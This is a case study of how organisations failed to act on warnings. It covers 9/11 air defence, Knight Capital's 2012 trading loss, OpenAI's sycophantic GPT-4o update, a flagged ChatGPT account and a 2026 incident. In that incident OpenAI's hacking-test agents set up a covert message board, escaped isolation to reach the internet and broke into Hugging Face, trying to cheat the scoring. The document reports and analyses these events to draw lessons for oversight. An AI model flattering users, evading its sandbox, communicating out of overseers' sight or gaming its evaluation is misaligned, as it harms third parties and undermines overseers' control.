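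A controller who learned of a hijacking was supposed to tell a supervisor, and managers would pass the news up to a hijack coordinator at headquarters. The coordinator would ask the Pentagon's command centre for a fighter escort, and the command centre would ask the office of the Secretary of Defense. If that office approved, the order would go down through NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. The fighters would follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it. This procedure assumed that the hijackers wanted to land and negotiate, and that the aircraft would stay visible until they did.

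The north-eastern sector of NORAD, known as NEADS, was responsible for the area where all four hijackings took place. The times below are all in the morning:

| Flight | Controllers suspect a hijacking | FAA headquarters hears | NEADS hears | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | by 8:32 | 8:38 | 8:46, World Trade Center |
| United 175 | 8:53 | after the crash (Command Center told at 9:01) | 9:03 | 9:03, World Trade Center |
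| American 77 | about 9:20 | 9:24, as a lost aircraft | 9:34, as a lost aircraft | 9:37, Pentagon |
| United 93 | 9:32 | 9:34 | 10:07 | 10:03, Pennsylvania |

The pilots of American 11 stopped answering their controller in Boston at 8:14. Brief radio failures were not unusual, and he recognised a hijacking only when he heard a man telling the passengers not to move. FAA headquarters knew by 8:32 but did not call the Pentagon. Boston's managers tried to reach the military themselves without waiting for headquarters, including through a base in Atlantic City that no longer kept fighters ready. When they got through to NEADS just before 8:38, staff there first asked whether this was an exercise. Colonel Robert Marr, the commander there, asked Major General Larry Arnold for permission to launch two fighters. Arnold recalled telling him to go ahead and saying "we'll get authorities later".

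The fighters took off at 8:53, after American 11 had crashed. Even an immediate call would probably not have got them there in time. If Boston had reached NEADS at 8:25 and everything else had taken as long as it did, the fighters would have taken off at about 8:40. They were 153 miles from New York, about 16 minutes away at the speed they later flew to Manhattan. They would have arrived about ten minutes after the first crash and seven minutes before the second, without permission to shoot and without knowing which aircraft to look for. The warning was also not unusually slow for the time. The 9/11 Commission counted 25 minutes from American 11's last normal radio contact to the call to NEADS, compared with 28 minutes in 1999, when the golfer Payne Stewart's plane stopped responding.

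The controller responsible for United 175 was also searching for American 11, which had already crashed, so he took about four minutes to notice that the code from United 175's transponder, which identifies the aircraft on radar, had changed. At about 8:55 a manager in New York tried to alert the regional managers, but they were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably American 11, and refused to be disturbed.

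American 77 vanished from radar at 8:56. Its controller in Indianapolis did not know about the other hijackings and concluded that the aircraft had crashed. His centre asked the air force and the state police to look for wreckage. It also reported the loss of contact to a regional office at 9:09, which took another 15 minutes to pass the report to headquarters. A software problem hid the aircraft's radar echo from Indianapolis for eight minutes, and when the echo reappeared, the staff were looking in the wrong direction. If they had known that American 11's hijackers had switched off its transponder, they would have had good reason to check whether American 77 had turned round. American 77 flew towards Washington undetected for 36 minutes.

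NEADS heard that American 77 was missing only because its staff had phoned an FAA centre about something else. At 9:21 Boston had told them that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington. This was wrong. The report had come from FAA headquarters, though the Commission never found out who started it, and Boston's direct line to the military carried it as quickly as it had carried the first warning. Within three minutes NEADS had ordered fighters to take off from Langley, in Virginia, to intercept an aircraft that had already crashed. The fighters flew out over the ocean because of a misunderstanding about their flight plan, and they were about 150 miles away when American 77 hit the Pentagon.

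Headquarters had its longest warning about United 93, learning of the hijacking 29 minutes before the crash. At 9:36 the controllers in Cleveland asked the Command Center whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The Command Center replied that people much higher up had to decide and were working on it. At 9:49 the Command Center asked headquarters about fighters again. "Oh, God, I don't know," someone answered, adding that everybody had just left the room. Nobody at headquarters asked the military for help with this flight. Boston had reached the military an hour earlier by acting without permission, but Cleveland asked first and never got a decision. The passengers fought the hijackers, who crashed the plane in a field about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

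### Why the pilots had no order to shoot

Vice President Dick Cheney was in a shelter at the White House when a military aide told him, between 10:10 and 10:15, that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles away. He authorised fighters to engage it. He later said that President George W. Bush had given permission in an earlier call, and Bush also remembered doing so. The aircraft was United 93, which had crashed several minutes before. The Secret Service was following a projection of its route and did not know it was down.

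A White House officer passed the authorisation to the Pentagon's command centre, and it went down through NORAD. At 10:31 Arnold had his staff tell NEADS by instant message that the vice president had cleared them to shoot down aircraft that did not respond.

The commander at NEADS told the 9/11 Commission that he did not pass the shootdown authorisation to the pilots because he was unaware of its ramifications. Two of his officers were unsure how the pilots would, or should, proceed with it. The pilots from Langley did not know that the threat came from hijacked airliners, and the lead pilot thought Russia might have fired a cruise missile. Their instructions were to identify an aircraft's type and tail number, and at about 10:10 NEADS had told them not to shoot. NEADS staff had no procedure for shooting down an airliner and would have had to invent one while deciding whether to kill the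 civilians on board.

Nobody reported this back up the chain. At 10:39 Cheney told Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, that the pilots had the instruction and that he understood they had already shot down a couple of aircraft. Meanwhile, other fighters were taking off from Andrews air base near Washington. A general there had contacted the Secret Service, which relayed White House instructions, and he let his pilots decide for themselves whether to fire. NORAD did not know about these fighters. By 10:45, two groups of fighters were over Washington with different rules about when to fire.

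United 93 had already crashed, so the delay did not deprive the military of a chance to stop it. NORAD officials maintained that they would have shot it down if it had kept flying, but they wrongly believed that they had had 47 minutes' notice. The Commission estimated that the plane would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, but the authorisation did not reach NEADS until 10:31.

A faster order could also have killed the wrong people. At about 10:30 officials in the shelter heard a report of another hijacked plane only five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorised the fighters to "take out" the aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. Officials also suspected that Delta 1989 had been hijacked, but it was an ordinary passenger flight and landed safely in Cleveland. Pilots might have recognised either mistake before firing, but nobody could have reversed a shootdown,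 so senior approval made sense if it could arrive in time.

Bush later gave that approval in advance, authorising two air force generals to order a hijacked airliner shot down as a "last resort", according to The Independent's *USAF 'can shoot down hijacked planes'*. A NORAD spokesman quoted by Fox News (2015) said they could act alone only if there was no time to consult their superiors. This keeps the decision with senior officers but spares them several conversations during an attack.

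### The order to land

The decision that worked came from the Command Center. Benedict Sliney was its national operations manager, and 11 September was his first day in the post. But he had started in air traffic control in 1964 and, according to the U.S. Naval Academy, had been a traffic flow manager at the same centre since 2000.

Local managers had already begun to act. Within a few minutes of the second crash, Boston stopped departures from airports under its control, and New York closed its airspace. At about 9:25 a manager at the Command Center asked headquarters whether it wanted to stop take-offs nationwide. While executives discussed this, the Command Center gave the order itself. At 9:42 it learned from the news that a plane had hit the Pentagon, and Sliney then ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 soon landed without an accident. By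 12:16 no commercial or private flights remained in American airspace, according to the National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021).

At a hearing of the 9/11 Commission (2004), Senator Slade Gorton asked Sliney why he had not gone through the usual command structure. Sliney replied, "I believed I had the authority." He was responsible for running the national airspace safely, and his centre had already stopped flights across much of the East Coast that morning. His supervisors and specialists had advised him on the order to land. Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy administrator, agreed that Sliney had the authority and pointed out that the Command Center stopped flights every day, though on a far smaller scale.

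No rule specifically allowed Sliney to order all aircraft to land. His authority came from his job and from routine practice, and that seems to have been enough. The Command Center was in contact with controllers all over the country, so he had centralised information on which to base a central decision. A controller in Cleveland could not have done this alone, because the aircraft had to land in an orderly way in every region at once.

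In the same quarter of an hour that the Command Center got thousands of aircraft to land on its own authority, it was also dealing with United 93, for which it had no such authority to seek military help. Its staff knew as much about the flight as anyone at headquarters, and were supplying headquarters with its information. But they had no role in requesting fighters, and the question went to people who did not answer it, so the centre failed to get a request to the military.

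Landing every aircraft was the easier of the two decisions. It stranded a great many travellers, but the aircraft could take off again later, so a mistake would have been expensive and reversible. The order did nothing to stop the four hijackings, since three of the aircraft had already crashed and hijackers were flying the fourth. It was a precaution against further attacks, when nobody knew how many there would be.

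Someone can also have authority without knowing it. Sliney told the 9/11 Commission about an incident in 2004, when he was managing approaches to New York and his staff saw an unidentified aircraft heading for the city at 300 knots. NORAD asked whether he was requesting military intervention. He did not know whether he was allowed to, and had to ask NORAD and FAA headquarters, who discussed the benefits of collaboration before confirming that he was. This took several minutes, with the aircraft covering five nautical miles a minute, and it was already south-east of Manhattan by the time he had his answer. The aircraft turned out to be on a photographic mission.

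### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong at the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

In late July a technician installed new code on the servers that sent Knight's orders to the market but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, some customers' orders activated an old program still on that server. The program kept sending orders because its check for whether it had bought or sold enough no longer worked.

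From about 8:01, a Knight system sent 97 automated emails to a group of staff, each naming the order system and giving the error "Power Peg disabled", a reference to the old program. Trading began at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the people who received them generally didn't read them. Nobody acted on them or used them to diagnose the problem once trading had started.

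The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff noticed a problem when the market opened, as a large volume of shares began to build up in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

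Knight's technology team tried to find and fix the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then activated the old program on those servers too, which made the problem worse. The team had reasonably suspected the newest change, but they could have contained the damage first by disconnecting the system from the market, whichever server was at fault.

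Spread evenly over the 45 minutes, the loss comes to

$460 million / 45 = $10.2 million a minute,

or about $170,000 a second. The real rate must have varied, especially after the failed repair, and the final figure also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares. But it gives a rough idea of what a decision was worth. At this rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million and saved $409 million. The $12 million that Knight paid to settle the case, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its rule on market access, equals about 70 seconds of trading.

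Disconnecting would have failed customers whose orders Knight was handling correctly, and at the opening the staff did not know how large the loss would be. But even if they had thought there was only a 5 per cent chance of an error on this scale, stopping after five minutes would have saved 0.05 × $409 million, or about $20 million, on average. Unless a needless interruption would have cost more than that, they should have stopped first and investigated afterwards.

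The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for responding to incidents, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight already shut down some strategies in one of its trading groups automatically when they passed a loss limit. It had also had a smaller incident in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems allowed the same kind of mistake.

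### Alerts without an owner

Knight's staff had learned to ignore emails of this type, and an error in a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 may not have seemed urgent, so the early signal was probably less obvious then than it looks now. The SEC called the emails only a potential opportunity to find the fault, and concluded that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses.

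For that to work, someone would have had to own the alerts. An alert has an owner if a particular person has to read it within a set time and knows what to do about it. Sending it to a group can make this less likely, because each member can assume that someone else is reading it. At Knight, 97 messages in 89 minutes, on the morning new code was going live, would have justified a phone call to the technician even from an owner who did not understand the old program.

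Responsibility had been unclear at the FAA as well. After the second crash, Boston asked the Command Center to get a warning to pilots across the country to protect their cockpits. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone there acted on the request. The Commission's hearing revealed that the call had gone to Ellen King, who had taken over Sliney's desk and telephone so that he could concentrate on operations. Sliney never heard about the request and assumed that she must have passed it on to someone. Several FAA officials thought that warning pilots was the airlines' job.

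Ed Ballinger, a dispatcher at United Airlines, began sending warnings to his flights on his own initiative at 9:19. United 93 received one at 9:24, and the puzzled captain asked him to confirm it. The hijackers attacked at 9:28. Boston air traffic control had requested a national warning at 9:07, so issuing it promptly could have given the crew some 20 minutes to prepare instead of four.

The conference calls that morning had the same weakness, because neither the FAA nor the military had made sure that someone who could act was listening. The FAA added the Pentagon's command centre to its hijacking call at about 9:20, and Belger assumed that the military was hearing everything, as it had in the dozens of hijackings he had dealt with before. But the officer on the line listened only now and then, because he had more urgent work and found the information of little value. The military's call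 had no FAA representative until 10:17, and the person who then joined had no responsibility for hijackings.

### What carries over to AI agents

Sliney could stop traffic because his post already gave him that power, and his staff knew how to carry out the order. Knight's technicians may have been able to disconnect their system, but nobody had told them when they should, so they kept trying to repair it. But Sliney's order to land came almost an hour after the first crash, which is longer than Knight's entire incident lasted. For software that loses $10 million a minute, even a person with full authority to stop it may be too slow, and an automatic limit is safer.

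An AI developer could easily end up in Knight's position. Agents can take thousands of actions while people are still looking for the cause of the first one, and a mistaken repair can spread a fault to machines that were working. Developers can have software terminate AI workloads automatically, so that cutting off a system doesn't have to wait for staff to find the cause.

But Knight had an unusually clear measure of trouble. It could have compared the orders leaving its system with those coming in, or the value of the shares it held with a dollar limit. No similar figure shows whether an agent needs to open a particular file for its task. A developer can limit an agent's spending or network connections, but the agent may do serious harm within those limits, and limits strict enough to catch every case would stop a lot of legitimate work.

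Knight also controlled the connection through which all its faulty orders passed. An agent already running on another company's machines may not depend on any one connection, which makes it more like the hijacked aircraft. The hijackers switched off the transponders on three of them, and controllers who relied on those signals struggled to find them. Thousands of pilots obeyed Sliney's order to land, but the hijackers of United 93 kept flying towards Washington. An agent might also ignore an instruction to stop, so its developer needs a way to cut off its computing power.

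## Concerns that arrived and were overruled: GPT-4o in 2025 and a flagged ChatGPT account

Knight Capital's staff generally did not read the emails that could have warned them. In April 2025, OpenAI's decision-makers knew that some of their expert testers were uneasy about an update to ChatGPT, and they released it anyway. Two months later, the company considered reporting a ChatGPT user to the police and decided against it. In both OpenAI cases, the information had reached someone who could act, so getting it there faster would not have helped.

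### How the flattering update got through

GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The April update made it sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. The company has a model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to favour those that score well. For this update it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, though users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding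 sycophancy in check.

Before the release, staff ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. They also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and tracks their ratings, preferences and usage. Those users seemed to like it. Expert testers then had long conversations with the model, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not explicitly name sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI researchers were studying related problems.

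OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results solely because of the testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". It has not said who made the decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could contain the problem fairly quickly because the old model still existed. But it had not announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, so users who noticed a change had little information to explain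 it.

OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. The company mentioned them only in its second explanation, on 2 May. Anyone who read just the first would have thought that nobody had noticed anything before the launch.

### Why the testers' doubt lost to good numbers

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. He was right in hindsight, but the decision was not absurd. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and any such update changes how the model feels to talk to. OpenAI has not published how often testers were uneasy about versions that turned out to be fine. If testers were usually uneasy about such versions, this warning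 was close to what Wohlstetter called noise.

The bigger problem was that the A/B test could not detect this fault. It measured whether users approved of the model, and training had pushed the model to win that approval, so a flattering model would pass at least as easily as a good one.

When users enjoy flattery, their approval is no evidence that a model isn't flattering them, however many users take part in a test. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there was a 10 per cent chance before testing that the update was seriously sycophantic, and that users like 80 per cent of sound updates and 90 per cent of sycophantic ones. A good A/B result then raises the chance of serious sycophancy slightly, to 11 per cent. If testers feel uneasy about 20 per cent of sound updates and 60 per cent of sycophantic ones, their unease raises it further, to 27 per cent, assuming their reactions are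 independent of the users' reactions.

An average can also hide rare harm. If the model seriously harmed one user in 10,000, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about one such person, and that person might well have pressed thumbs-up. At the same rate, 50,000 people would be harmed among 500 million users.

The testers' concerns also had less formal weight than a failed safety test. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do directly, and problems with the model's personality did not count in the same way. Like Columbia's engineers, the testers were in effect expected to show that there was a danger before anyone would delay the launch to look for one. "Slightly off" gave the decision-makers nothing definite to check. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that testers were told to focus on tone and style, with no explicit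 mention of sycophancy. OpenAI says only that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the newsletter is right, the instructions may have helped to make the warning vague.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results are good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and would announce even subtle updates.

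The new tests should catch a repeat of the same fault. The promise about qualitative evidence matters more for faults that nobody has thought to test for, but outsiders can check it only if OpenAI reveals that it held back a model with good metrics. OpenAI later wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it had improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that emerge only over a long conversation. That may reduce some of the harm a flattering model could do, but it doesn't give testers any more say over a launch.

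### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

In June 2025 one of OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026 the account holder carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy confirmed the company's part in these events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O’Leary, 2026).

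The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account of the internal discussion from anonymous sources, which Seal (2026), in *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack*, summarised for Bloomberg. OpenAI has confirmed only part of it:

| Question | What OpenAI has confirmed | What anonymous sources told the Journal |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system flag? | Possible "furtherance of violent activities" | Scenarios involving gun violence, over several days |
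| What did staff recommend? | The company considered a referral to the police | About a dozen staff debated it, and some urged leaders to alert the police |
| Why was there no referral? | Reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning | |

It is also unclear who made the decision in June 2025. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, told a British public inquiry that experts in the legal team make these judgement calls. The article does not say who decided in this case, and it is weak evidence because it gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge attack. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* summarises an earlier description by OpenAI, in which human reviewers could report anyone they judged to be an imminent threat.

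CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the threshold was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent. But O'Leary wrote that they had found no credible and imminent *planning*, which is a narrower test than risk, because someone can be dangerous without telling a chatbot whom they mean to attack, how or when.

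Waiting until a danger is imminent also makes sense only if someone keeps watching. When OpenAI banned the account, it could no longer see what the user did there next. The user had a second account. The company's system for catching returning offenders missed it, and staff found it only after the attacker's name became public.

The police had information that OpenAI lacked. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that, according to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the attacker had a history of mental health contacts with police. A referral in June would have let an officer consider that history alongside the conversations. Nobody can say whether this would have prevented the attack. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the RCMP confirmed OpenAI contacted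 them after the attack.

### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI told CityNews that it tries not to over-enforce its rules because an unannounced police visit to someone's home can be distressing and reporting users raises privacy concerns. People write to ChatGPT about violence in fiction, history, politics and their own lives, and a reviewer cannot ask them what they meant. A visit from armed officers might go badly for someone in a mental health crisis. If users expected to be reported, some might stop discussing violent thoughts with a system that could direct them to help.

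The number of cases also matters. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that describe violence, and ten of the users intend to commit it. With a strict threshold, the reviewers report five of those ten and 50 of the others. With a looser one, they report eight of the ten and 1,000 of the others. The looser threshold finds three more dangerous people but also produces 950 more needless reports, or about 317 for each additional person found. Many people would accept that if a report led to a discreet check of police records, but fewer would if it always led to a visit.

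OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter. The total therefore does not show how many referrals were justified or whether the number had risen since the attack.

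OpenAI can send far more reports of other kinds. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. But an illegal image is usually evidence in itself, whereas someone has to interpret a violent conversation, so this volume doesn't show that OpenAI could judge as many conversations well.

### What OpenAI changed

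O'Leary wrote that the referral criteria had become more flexible, to allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered the account today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

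O'Leary wrote 16 days after the attack that outside experts had begun helping with the criteria "several months ago", so the work seems to have started before the attack. She did not mention anyone reviewing accounts that the company had banned under the old criteria. Unless staff do that, a lower threshold helps only with new cases.

By April 2026, OpenAI was describing a procedure in which trained staff review what the automated systems flag and pass the more serious cases on for in-depth investigation using structured criteria. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It thus kept the wording of the threshold but accepted a wider range of evidence that someone had crossed it.

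OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. In court, though, the company disputes that it had a duty to do so, arguing that, unlike a psychotherapist, it should not have to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The comparison with therapists is imperfect, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions. But OpenAI already gives such warnings voluntarily, so the dispute is partly about whether a court may judge how well it does so.

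In September, British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). On 3 December, a US judge ordered the release of the conversations with narrow redactions (CityNews, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*). The conversations should help outsiders judge what information the reviewers had, but they won't reveal what the staff said to each other.

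### If a dissenting reviewer could escalate

The decision-makers already knew about the objection to the GPT-4o update, so a right to escalate it would probably not have stopped the update, but a right to delay the launch might have. Suppose one tester could hold an update for a week while colleagues tried to turn "slightly off" into something they could measure. They could have collected the conversations that felt wrong, put the old and new models' answers side by side, and asked people who had not seen them before what had changed. Users would have kept the earlier version in the meantime, so a needless delay would have done little harm. Even if testers had objected to all five earlier updates, the delays would have added up to five weeks in a year. A week's delay might still not have revealed the problem, since OpenAI recognised it only after releasing the model to everyone.

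If the Journal's sources are right, some staff had already taken their concerns about the banned account to leaders. A stronger rule would let any reviewer contact the police alone, but as with stop authority, a mistake becomes more likely as more people can act alone. If 12 reviewers each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a harmless user, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one of them would do so.

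Requiring a second approval is reasonable because a police visit can't be undone. A dissenting reviewer could instead have the right to a new decision from a specialist in violent behaviour, and to a later review that includes a search for new accounts. The later review would have given OpenAI another chance to find the second account before February. The specialist might not have changed the decision in June. According to O'Leary, the case would qualify under the new criteria, but a specialist applying the old ones could easily have reached the same decision as the company.

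## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, May to July 2026: who knew what, and when

In both of the earlier OpenAI cases, the concern reached the people who made the decision. In early July 2026, the leaders handling a security incident at the company did not know that its AI agents had built themselves a message board, although on-call staff had found one eight days earlier. Within a week, agents in the same kind of test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

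### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, using a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. It switched off the safeguards that normally block such work so that it could see the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, in an isolated environment without internet access. But agents left messages for each other on an internal service that supplied them with software. They also reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

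The agents were trying to cheat. Of the exercises they discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the fullest outside account, explains that the agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

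The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets.

### The dates

Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. The last column shows which step of the response failed.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What failed |
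|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | Report: the leaders of the July response do not know about the board. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and find the board, but advise that the test need not stop. | Decision, and then report |
| 5 July | The shared service has broken down. Responders open a security incident and find that someone has taken administrator control of it. | Recognition: the leaders do not know about the board or what it means. |
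| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. | Decision, based on an incomplete picture |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Observation: OpenAI does not notice. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out. | |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer that the attack may have affected. | Recognition |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts the investigation. | Recognition or decision: staff begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later. |
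| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that they are investigating the same attack. | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack. | |

From the first observation to the alert that set off the response took

5 + 30 + 19 = 54 days,

counting the rest of May, all of June and 19 days of July. The June alert came 22 days before that final alert, and the intrusion began 8 days before it. For preventing the attack, the time before 11 July matters more. OpenAI had 46 days after the first observation and 14 after the June alert.

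Only part of this time was spent getting a report to someone who could act. On 27 June the people investigating had access to most of the important facts, and they judged that no action was needed.

### What one team saw in May

One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) says only that OpenAI knew. The company has not named the team or said whether its members told anyone. Perhaps nobody reported the behaviour, or perhaps someone did and the report stopped before it reached the leaders responsible for incidents. The first problem calls for a clear duty to report, and the second for someone required to answer reports.

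The behaviour may not have looked like a security matter. The first message, on 12 May, was a request for a missing file. Researchers who train models routinely see them look for shortcuts, and OpenAI describes this kind of cheating as a long-standing problem found in every current frontier model. A research team could easily have taken the board for another shortcut, while a security specialist would have been more likely to notice that agents were getting past the barriers around them. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, so staff may not have known whom to tell.

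Several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up improvised boards since at least May. They said this during the investigation after the attack, so they may not have known it beforehand. If they knew at the time, familiarity may have made the boards seem less serious, as it did with foam strikes on the space shuttle.

OpenAI's understanding of the early weeks kept changing. At a security conference on 5 August, two of its staff traced the breach back to 7 May, according to *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026). The technical report three weeks later listed a file that an agent had written to the shared service on 20 April. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts by 13 May and used them to send Hugging Face oddly formatted files. He and others thought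 this looked like a search for weaknesses but found no sign that it led to a breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the events of 13 May, but the researchers thought the activity went further than OpenAI had described.

Wiedermann-Moeller believes that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July attack. He may be right, but there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI saw it at the time. The trace therefore shows what better monitoring might have found, but it can't be counted as an early signal. The team's observation later that month is evidence of what people at the company already knew.

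The delay gave the incident time to grow, and it may also have let the model learn the behaviour that caused it. The agents that set up a new board on 8 July had been in training while the earlier board and internet access existed. OpenAI later found that agents shared data without permission increasingly often over one of the training runs behind the model, and that training had rewarded the use of improvised channels. If so, closing the gap in July could not undo what the model had learned since May.

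### The decision on 27 June

The June alert is the part of the case that is hardest to blame on decision-makers far from the incident. A monitoring tool detected unusual network activity, and responders traced it to the correct test. They found that agents were using the shared service to leave messages for each other and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

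Staff low in the organisation made the judgement, although OpenAI has not said who received the advice or whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test themselves. No executive had refused a stop and no request was waiting for approval, so centralised authority alone does not explain what went wrong. Authority to stop the test would not have helped either, because the people most likely to use it saw no need. Columbia's engineers, by contrast, wanted photographs but could not get anyone to approve them.

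Agents in a hacking test produce a lot of activity that looks like hacking, so responders may have felt they had explained the strange traffic once they knew it came from such a test. But coming from a test did not make it harmless. OpenAI had set up the test to prevent agents from communicating or moving through its network, and these agents were doing both.

OpenAI stopped its cyber evaluations about a week after 27 June, repaired the shared service, and had agents back on the internet within two days. A stop on 27 June followed by the same repair would probably not have prevented the attack. The company needed a clear report from the June investigation that the agents were cooperating, and it needed that report to reach the people who would have to deal with the next alert.

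### Repairing the service on 5 July

Late on 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought the shared service down. The next day, responders found accounts and programs that did not belong there and concluded that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' passwords. By early 6 July they had a rebuilt version running with the known flaw fixed, and later that day OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker.

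This response would have been quick and competent for an ordinary break-in, but the agents still had the same impossible exercises and the same reasons to look for another way out. OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service, less than 47 hours after it came online. By that afternoon they had a new message board.

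The leaders of the response knew about the break-in but not about the board, and the board changed what the break-in meant. Suppose that 1,000 agents are each looking for a new way out, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.63.

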